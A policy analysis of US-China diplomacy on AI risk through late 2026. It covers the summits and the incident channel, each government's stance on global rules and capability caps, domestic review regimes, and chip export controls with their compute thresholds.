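# US-China cooperation on AI risk: binding limits or narrow engagement

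## The choice and the record of talks so far

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their governments compete to lead in AI, but both face dangers from it that would cross borders. Their officials have met at intervals since 2023 to discuss those dangers. In September 2026 they set up a standing dialogue on AI and agreed to open a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Neither country has accepted a limit on what it may build.

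A negotiator for either side therefore has to decide what to ask for. The ambitious option is a binding agreement, which both states would treat as obligatory, with stated limits and consequences for breaking them. It would cap the development of frontier models (those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time), and the two governments would have to conclude it before any disaster, without the political pressure one would create. The cautious option is contact that constrains neither side much, such as warnings about accidents, exchanges on how to test models for safety, and pledges about military use. A government could pursue both, since regular contact may make a limit negotiable later. But the two options compete for the attention of a few senior people, and anyone who thinks a disaster is close will consider a hotline inadequate without a cap.

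### The dangers both countries share

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that is acting against their intentions. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) disagreed about how likely such a catastrophe is, but none disputed that an extinction event would devastate the US and China along with everyone else.

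Misuse by third parties is the danger that terrorists or criminals use a powerful model for their own purposes. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing (Tsinghua CISS) warns that small groups or even individuals could gain biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had.

In an essay, Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center, says a military accident could start when one side's AI system malfunctions and the other side mistakes the error for an attack. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarized the essay in May 2026.

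The last danger is a race in which companies and governments skimp on safety work for fear of falling behind. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US company Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown of AI development and warned in the same announcement that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

These dangers do not all have the same remedy. Either country can reduce misuse by guarding its own models better, although a determined group could then turn to the other country's models. An AI race is harder for one country to leave on its own, because it would fall behind if its rival did not slow down too, and it cannot be sure that its rival will.

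### Four levels of cooperation

What the two governments might do together runs from almost nothing to a treaty, and it helps to fix four levels along the way.

The least demanding option is safety in parallel. Each country makes its own AI safer, perhaps with limited sharing of knowledge, and neither promises the other anything. The executive order that President Donald Trump signed in June 2026 is an example. Under the order, the government asks American developers to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. China has no part in the arrangement but still gains if the review catches a dangerous model.

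One step up is exchange and notification, in which governments share information without limiting what either may build. An example is the incident channel agreed in September 2026, a standing line by which one government would warn the other of a serious event involving an AI model. Another is the proposal in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) that the talks stay a modest, non-negotiated exchange of technical best practices.

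With matched voluntary rules, the two governments adopt and announce the same rule, then rely on each other's word. They did this in November 2024, when their leaders affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nobody inspects compliance, and a government that quietly dropped the rule would break no treaty.

A binding and verified agreement adds both an obligation and verification, the means by which one state establishes that another is keeping an agreement. Such a treaty might forbid either country to train a model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, and let each country's inspectors check the other's data centers for violations. The two countries have no such agreement on AI. Amodei described a route toward one at the United Nations Security Council on September 23, 2026. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*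 (Roytburg, 2026), he would begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems for verifying each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system.

Most specialists who write about the talks expect them to stay well short of a treaty. Xiao calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommends narrow cooperation where both countries plainly share the risks, such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation and joint or parallel exercises. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* forecasts a process of at least one to two years. The process would yield several layers rather than a single arms-control treaty or a purely technical exchange. These would include evaluation channels between expert bodies, political oversight, and narrow confidence-building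 measures (modest steps to reduce misreading between rivals without limiting their forces), beginning with cybersecurity and biological misuse.

These are judgments about what the governments will accept, not about whether narrow steps would be enough to prevent a loss of control. A person can consistently think that a treaty is out of reach for now and that nothing less would be enough.

### From Bletchley to Geneva, and then a gap

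The United States and China first endorsed the same statement on the dangers of advanced AI at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, and Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, attended. Both countries joined the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm but made no binding commitments to address it.

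Two weeks later President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in California and agreed that their governments should talk about AI directly. The talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one.

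The Geneva meeting was the first formal meeting on AI between the two governments, and it produced little. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* likens it to setting up the table, because each side issued its own account and there was no joint statement, project or new framework of rules. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research laboratory, calls the outcomes modest. MacCarthy and Schonander link the stall to the make-up of the delegations, and they urge both countries to send senior officials together with technical experts.

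Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reports that the two countries agreed to a second round of talks when Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited Beijing in August 2024, but the round never took place. The nuclear statement that November came from the leaders themselves, and official talks on AI risk then stopped for the rest of Biden's term and the first sixteen months of Trump's second.

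Meanwhile, some people in China's policy world pressed for a restart. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving "Track 1" talks, which are between officials rather than scholars or companies. The following month, at the Munich Security Conference, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI. Neither spoke for the government, though people of their standing rarely go far beyond what it will tolerate.

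### Beijing, May 2026

The restart came out of Trump's visit to Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. On the flight home, he told reporters that the two sides had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails," according to briefs.co's *Trump Says He And Xi Talked AI Guardrails. Nothing Got Signed* (2026). The two sides had signed nothing and announced no framework or working group by the end of the trip. The Next Web considered the remark more "a procedural signal" than a policy announcement.

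Four days after Trump left, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported his statement in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The two governments described the purpose of the talks differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements and gave them the narrow aim of stopping powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Guo spoke more broadly of promoting the development of AI and improving its governance. Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had suggested a "race to the top" on safety. Bessent's version would have the two states work together to guard against everyone else, while leaving their own programs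 largely alone. China's wording is broad enough to allow almost any agenda, including one that Washington might not want.

Mythos, a frontier model from Anthropic, was part of the background to the summit. On the day Trump arrived, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, published an essay on how the two powers could coexist. It used Mythos to illustrate its claim that general-purpose AI is advancing fast and that managing its risks has become a global issue. It also warned that a loss of control could set off nuclear, biological, financial and other crises, and argued that only China and the United States have the capacity and convening power to lead a response.

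So an American company's model had become part of the Chinese argument for talks by the time the leaders met. It is much less certain how much the model mattered in their conversation. Bessent's concern with non-state actors is consistent with a worry about misuse of such a model, but that evidence is circumstantial, and the Chinese announcement gave no details about the scope of the talks that could settle the question.

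### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they started after about eighteen. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the two sides aimed to hold them shortly before Xi's visit to the United States, and they did.

On Sunday, September 20, Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York for a meeting about trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in its headline but covers it in only one closing sentence. Bessent gave more detail, saying that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that bear on national security. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the two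 countries' first dialogue on AI, as Roytburg reports. The Geneva talks took place more than two years earlier, so the ministry was presumably counting from the agreement in Beijing.

The choice of officials matters. Diplomats and national security staff held the Geneva talks. In 2026 trade negotiators handled the subject. They have direct access to both leaders, but they also have a full agenda of tariffs and minerals to get through first.

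Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and other technology executives attended the state dinner. The White House published a fact sheet late on the last evening, and the Chinese side issued its own version on September 26. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quote and report the American text. Quotations from the Chinese version below use the English text of Xinhua's four-sentence bulletin, *Urgent* (2026).

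| Point | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Status | "established" | "agreed to establish" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | "the next round to be held in November" |
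| Incident channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" |
| Common term | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No mention |

The two versions describe the channel's purpose in almost the same words, which suggests that officials had agreed on that phrase. The obvious difference is that the American text says "superintelligence", which the Trump administration uses as a new name for AI in general. The word ordinarily means AI that far exceeds human ability, and a reader who took it in that sense would wrongly conclude that the channel covers only such systems. The White House says that Xi agreed to use the term too, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributes that claim to the White House alone. Xinhua wrote "artificial intelligence" in September and was still using it in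 November, when it reported what Xi had told Trump in Shenzhen. The difference hardly matters for an exchange of views, but the scope of the central term would be one of the first things to settle in a binding agreement, and the two governments have not yet published the same term.

The two accounts also differ in smaller ways. Washington described an existing dialogue, while Beijing said the two sides had agreed to set one up. Yet Xinhua's phrase "the next round" implies an earlier round, presumably the New York meeting. The wording of the date also differs, since "by November" allows an earlier month and "in November" does not.

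Neither government published a definition of an incident. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear how serious an incident would have to be for the channel to be used, or what kind of notice each side would give. Of the four levels, the September texts cover only exchange and notification. They contain no binding rules on how either country builds AI and nothing to verify.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry also announced a plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. In the report, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, interpreted the emphasis on working-level contact as an effort to make stability between the two countries "more durable and institutionalized." That is a fair reading of the intention,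 but an agreed next round can still fail to happen, as it did after Geneva.

Official enthusiasm was uneven in the days that followed. On September 28 China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). A day later Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing the technology because it would hurt American companies. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but have also said AI is valuable for global competition, which makes "aggressive action together" very difficult.

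### Shenzhen and the November round

The two presidents met for the third time that year on November 19, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts* (2026). The next day, Bessent reported that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

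Trump's own account was looser. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes him telling NBC that "it's good to have at least minimum guardrails" and, on what "minimum" meant, that "we didn't get into the definition." BigGo Finance is an aggregator, so the gist is more reliable than the exact words. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) gives the gist some support. It relays a Reuters report of a Fox News interview from the same day, in which Trump said that both leaders backed safety regulations and would work on reasonable rules.

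The quoted words support only the claim that both leaders thought some guardrails would be good, which is weaker than the BigGo headline's claim that they agreed on minimum guardrails. An agreement needs terms that a government could keep or break, and by Trump's account the two men did not discuss any. Still, the remark is a change from September, when Trump had rejected any work with Xi on governing AI.

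No public record shows that the round of the dialogue due in November took place. On November 11, Bessent was still describing a newly launched dialogue, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A separate "U.S.-China Political Dialogue" met in Beijing on November 12. The head of the Chinese Communist Party's International Department addressed it, and its guests came from American political parties, business and strategic circles. Xinhua's report on that event, *China, U.S. hold political dialogue in Beijing* (2026), does not mention AI. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention a round of AI talks either.

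Officials may have met without announcing it, or they may have decided that the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen was enough. The American commitment to an "exchange" by November could, read loosely, cover that conversation, but the Chinese promise of a "round" is harder to apply to it. By contrast, the trade body created by the same series of summits held its first meeting on November 13, according to BigGo Finance.

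Trump and Xi plan to meet a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The cuts in import duties and the future of the tariff truce appear to await that meeting, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, so AI will again share the agenda with trade.

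## What each government wants and what it refuses

Any proposal that reaches the two presidents in Miami will have to fit positions their governments have already taken in public. The US rejects global rules for AI, although it has begun to control which models its own companies release. China asks for global rules, but its main proposals do not limit how capable a model may be.

### Washington's refusal of global rules

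At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China, endorsed a closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States did not sign. Vice President JD Vance said at the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI." Trump took the same position at the General Assembly on September 22, 2026, two days before he received Xi at the White House. He said the United States would encourage the technology and reject any global mechanism to control it (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

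He returned to the subject in Shenzhen on November 19, in a speech to Asia-Pacific leaders before his meeting with Xi. AI was "almost completely good," he said, but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. News agencies differ on the wording of what he said next. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), an Indian agency report based on White House pool reports, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI." Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from the Turkish state agency, has "globalist regulation" instead. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also says he opposed global rules. "Globalist" is probably right, since it matches what he had told the UN.

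A president who opposes globalist regulation can still make a rule with one other government, and Trump may have meant that distinction when he chose the word. Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026) reports that he told reporters on November 20 that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together. The exact wording should carry little weight because it is a Russian state outlet's Chinese translation of an English remark, but the gist fits what he had told Fox News the day before. However, the rest of the Shenzhen sentence opposes anything that would "control and stifle" the technology, which excludes any rule that slows American companies, however few countries sign it.

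Bessent has been consistent about the aim behind the refusal, which is to stay ahead of China. In May he called the American lead "of utmost importance" and said it was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails, as Lawder reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to Seth's *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). After Shenzhen he argued that the lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported.

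On this view, the US lead is itself a safety measure. An official who holds it will think a cap on frontier models reduces safety unless the cap keeps China behind, and China has no reason to sign one that does. But Bessent's remark in May also supports the opposite policy. If Beijing negotiates because it is behind, Washington's bargaining position is strongest while the gap lasts, and the gap may close if Washington delays.

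### Bessent's November speech

The nearest thing to an official list of what Washington would accept is the speech that Bessent prepared for the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on November 10. He gave the dialogue two aims, to guard against shared risks and to prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarizes the three things he expected from it:

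- an exchange of best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release
- an exchange of best practices for keeping human judgment in command of the technology
- the incident channel

According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent described only the channel as agreed and said he "expected" the two exchanges. On November 10, human command was a topic on which officials might compare practices. Ten days later, Bessent presented it as a principle that the two presidents had accepted for military operations.

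In the same speech Bessent warned that "we should harbor no illusions about the differences between the United States and China." He said the two countries would not always have the same interests or approach every challenge in the same way. He spoke of reconciling "the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership." In practice, the talks go ahead while the race to build better models continues, and none of the three items would require an American company to build anything differently.

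*U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), a Xinhua report, includes the two aims of the dialogue and Bessent's hope for shared prosperity but omits the warning about differences and the three items. State media often trim a foreign speech to its friendly parts, so the omission is weak evidence about policy. Still, it suggests that Beijing values having the dialogue at least as much as its agenda.

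Bessent's speech also commits the administration only as long as Trump supports it, and Trump's statements have varied. In September he called fears about AI a hoax. On the morning of Xi's visit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is," and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" He apparently meant that Justice Department prosecutors would enforce existing law. By November he favored "minimum guardrails." A Chinese negotiator has good reason to ask which of these positions will hold in a year.

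### What Washington could offer to match

The US government has more say over frontier models than this language suggests. In ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, one contributor traces the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and said the model would be too destabilizing for cybersecurity to release publicly. Members of an administration that had opposed restrictions began to say some regulation might be prudent. The executive order on voluntary pre-release review followed in June 2026.

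The government soon went further than the order. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, then allowed them back on July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice.

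Washington could offer to match Beijing on pre-release review. Each government might announce that it will test its own country's frontier models, before anyone releases them, for whether they can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The commitments would be voluntary, and neither government would have to hand over a model or admit an inspector. China already requires an assessment before many public releases, so the idea would be familiar there.

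The first obstacle is that the American review is voluntary. Washington could promise only to ask its companies for access, unless it made the review compulsory and dropped its claim that it does not license models. The second obstacle is secrecy. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, and Beijing cannot match a procedure without knowing what it involves.

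Export law is a much weaker offer because it restricts who may receive a technology and is designed to exclude foreigners. A developer that withdraws a model under an export rule can still train its successor and use both internally. Beijing would see the June 12 withdrawal more as another denial of access than as American restraint.

In June the Commerce Department took two leading models off the market without waiting for Congress to pass a new law. This shows that the government can act quickly against a leading company when it wants to, and it is evidence against the argument, sometimes made, that no American government could hold its own AI companies to a limit. But the withdrawal lasted nineteen days and concerned release, not development, so it was far from a cap.

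Neither the June order nor the export rules limit what a company may train. This is the most important gap for a binding agreement because people could lose control of a model inside the company that built it, before any review begins.

### Beijing's preference for the United Nations

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on July 26, 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The White House had released its own plan, *Winning the Race*, three days earlier, with a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Most of the Chinese plan's thirteen points concern development: digital infrastructure, data, industrial uses, energy, open-source software and help for poorer countries. One point deals directly with safety and recommends timely risk assessment, different rules for different levels of risk, a system for testing and evaluation, and sharing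 information about threats.

By the summer of 2025, China had already endorsed, in general terms, two of the three items that Bessent listed sixteen months later. The plan does not cap training compute or capability, and it does not provide for inspectors.

On the same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively headquartered in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Xi promoted the organization at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea that November. China also treats the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI. In 2024 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. In Shanghai on July 17, 2026, Xi again called for shared governance rules and technical standards, EconoTimes reports.

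These forums suit China for reasons that have little to do with preventing catastrophe. Developing countries hold most of the votes in the General Assembly, and many of them want access to AI more than they want limits on it. China can offer them open models and infrastructure, and present American export controls as the obstacle to that access. China's preference for the UN also makes a binding agreement between the two powers harder to reach, because the UN is the forum Washington rejects most firmly. Beijing has shown since May that it will also talk bilaterally. But if the two governments negotiated a cap and then pressed it on everyone else, it would resemble the exclusive game that Li warned against, and China would lose standing with the countries it has courted.

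Xi said in the Oval Office on September 24 that AI must stay under human control, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, which Stan quotes. He also said the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other," and proposed that they jointly prevent the misuse of AI. The phrase about guarding against each other is presumably a criticism of export controls.

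The principle of "human control" appeals to negotiators because nobody opposes it, but its meaning is unsettled. It could mean that an officer approves every major strike, that developers can shut down a model that resists correction, or that the Chinese Communist Party keeps its authority over what AI systems tell people. Only the second directly addresses loss of control. EconoTimes notes that the ministry's account of the November meeting mentions no specific mechanism that the leaders agreed on for putting the principle into effect.

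### China's controls at home

China has far more AI regulation than the United States. ChinaFile counts dozens of binding and nonbinding documents. The main rules for language models are the interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. A company offering the public a service that could sway opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

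A technical standard from February 2024 requires the developer to assemble a bank of at least 2,000 test questions for the assessment, covering 31 listed risks. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Most of the risks concern content, such as subversion, discrimination, commercial violations and inaccurate answers, so a model could pass with a high score and still be able to help someone make a pathogen.

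The 2023 measures also exempt organizations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The main Chinese controls therefore have about the same limit as the American ones. Both governments look at a model when it is about to reach users, and neither caps what a laboratory may build and run internally.

China addresses the dangers of frontier AI more often in guidance and voluntary commitments than in binding law. Version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, covers loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons, but is not a law. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance, promising among other things to test their models for dangerous behavior.

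The most detailed document is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. It sets "red lines," levels of danger that a developer must not cross, and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. It applies them to cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. American companies use the same basic method in their own safety frameworks. If the two governments ever wanted a shared threshold, their specialists would at least start with similar concepts.

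China has no comprehensive AI law, but legal scholars have written three competing drafts, which a ChinaFile contributor compares. The draft from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would hold developers liable for inadequate safety testing. It would also fine companies that retaliate against employees who report safety concerns, and require suppliers of AI agents to let users revoke an agent's authority and stop it. There is some precedent for scholars' drafts becoming law. Zhang Xinbao of Renmin University led an expert draft on personal data in 2019, and the law China adopted in 2021 bears some similarity to it. The whistleblower protections would particularly interest foreign governments, which otherwise have few ways to learn what happens inside Chinese laboratories.

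### Whether Beijing's concern is sincere

Critics cited in ChinaFile say that Beijing has long been deceptive in military communication and arms control, and that it will use AI talks as a pretext to complain about export controls. China suspended nuclear arms-control talks with Washington in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, which suggests that it will withhold talks on catastrophic risk over other disputes.

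China's domestic priorities point in the same direction. In August 2025 the government set a target of bringing AI agents and similar applications into more than 90 percent of key sectors by 2030. The rules it backs with penalties mostly protect political order and consumers. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, graded seven AI companies on safety and gave its only failing grades to the two Chinese ones, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. The grading rewards companies for publishing their safety practices, which Chinese companies seldom do, so differences in disclosure may explain part of the gap.

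The case that China is sincere about AI risk rests on what its leaders tell their own officials. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called the risks of AI "unprecedented," though he said the same of the opportunities. A Communist Party decision in July 2024 had already called for an oversight system to keep AI safe. Such texts guide ministries and local governments, so they are unlikely to be meant only for Americans.

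Self-interest supports this too, because a ruling party whose first concern is political stability has good reason to fear a technology that escapes control. According to one ChinaFile contributor, Chinese officials sought access to Mythos and did not get it, and the leadership probably worries a great deal about an attack using such a model. But the same fear pushes China to catch up. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, predicts that the winners will be those who take the lead in using AI agents and computing power for attack as well as defense.

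China's behavior in autumn 2026 is modest evidence that Beijing does not talk about safety only to get chips, because it kept engaging when chips were not on offer. The American side kept export controls out of the New York meeting where it proposed the alert system, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), and China accepted the channel within a week. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened access to advanced chips again, and three days later Xi was still calling for coordination on safety. The evidence is only modest because a communication channel requires almost nothing of China, and China values dialogue with Washington for its own sake.

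Chinese officials probably do worry about losing control of AI, and they probably also use that worry to argue against export controls and to gain an appealing role at the UN. Their motives matter more if the two sides sign a pledge that nobody checks, because compliance would then depend on each government's intentions. With good verification, a government that joined for tactical reasons would still have to comply or risk exposure. Doubts about sincerity are therefore a reason to prefer commitments that can be checked, and they apply to Washington as well, given how far Trump's position moved between September and November.

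### Positions on five possible commitments

The two governments are closest on an alert channel and human control of military AI, but the details of both are unsettled. Neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither has explained how human control will work in practice.

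Inspection is the least explored issue. Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would pioneer an AI verification system to help enforce the ban on biological weapons. That shows some openness to checking other countries' compliance, but he did not offer to open American data centers to foreign inspectors. China has long declined to join nuclear limits with the United States because, it says, its arsenal is much smaller. If it believes it is behind in AI, it could make the same objection to a cap, and it might fear that inspectors would expose its weaknesses. This is an inference from its nuclear policy, not a stated policy on AI.

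In the table, "silent" means only that the statements named in the cell do not address the subject. An official may have addressed it elsewhere.

| Commitment | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Alert about serious incidents | Proposed it (Stanciuc) and calls it agreed (The Straits Times) | Agreed (Xinhua's September bulletin) |
| Exchange on safety testing | Expects to exchange best practices (The Straits Times) | Favors testing and sharing of risk information in general (2025 Action Plan); silent on a bilateral testing exchange (September bulletin) |
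| Human command of military AI | No major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne) | Human control of nuclear decisions (November 2024 statement); human control of AI in general (Stan) |
| Cap on capability | Rejects global control and anything that would "stifle" AI (Prokerala); silent on a cap between the two countries (Bessent's November speech) | Silent (2025 Action Plan, September bulletin) |
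| Inspection of AI development | Silent (September fact sheet, Bessent's November speech) | Silent (2025 Action Plan, September bulletin) |

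## Chips, open models and Taiwan: disputes that cut across any deal

The two governments also disagree over computer chips, the release and copying of AI models, hacking, and Taiwan. None of these disputes is mainly about AI safety, but each affects what a safety agreement could contain and whether it would last. Negotiators have to decide whether to keep these disputes out of the talks or use them as leverage.

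### Chips and rare earths

Companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of specialized chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used ones, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips and of the machines for making them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The restrictions also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so they apply to TSMC as well as Nvidia.

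The most advanced chip that China may buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, an older design. The Commerce Department began considering licence applications case by case in January 2026. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026). On their way to China, the chips must pass through the United States, which charges a 25 percent tariff on them.

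Beijing then kept most of the H200s out of the mainland. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) explains that American testing in transit raised fears of tampering and hidden backdoors, and that accepting the terms would have meant recognizing Washington's authority over the supply chain. China also wants to build up its own chipmakers. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that China's import licences required most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia has stopped shipping the chips to China and has not said why.

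A tenth of the Hong Kong stock, or 60,000 H200s, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about seven weeks. This assumes the chips run at 40 percent of their rated speed, which is about 10^15 operations per second each. California's law on frontier AI starts to apply at that size of training run.

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese companies' access to American chips in other countries' data centers. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) explains that the companies had been renting time on these chips, which the rules on physical shipments did not prevent. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data center will use advanced chips to supply Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance." This measure is a chip's speed multiplied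 by the length of the numbers it works with.

An H200 scores about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them, which would need about ten years for a run of 10^26 operations. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing abroad for modest services, but not enough in one place to train a frontier model. They cannot get around the limit by spreading the work over several sites, because linked data centers count as one, according to Morrison Foerster. Data centers already above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. The department also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion high, but it exempts American-owned buyers.

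The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Bessent's Treasury, which leads the AI talks with Beijing, therefore helped write the newest restriction on China's AI industry.

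Chinese officials objected at once. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "economic coercion" and said it went against what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

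China has a strong countermeasure in rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles. It refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China imposed export controls on some of these metals in April 2025 and widened them that October, when it also claimed authority over foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, a technique American chip rules had long used. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the October measures for a year. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the suspension has been extended only to January 10, 2027. A separate pause on restrictions covering other critical minerals runs to January 27, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions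 suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). The April 2025 licensing rules for seven rare earths have remained in force throughout.

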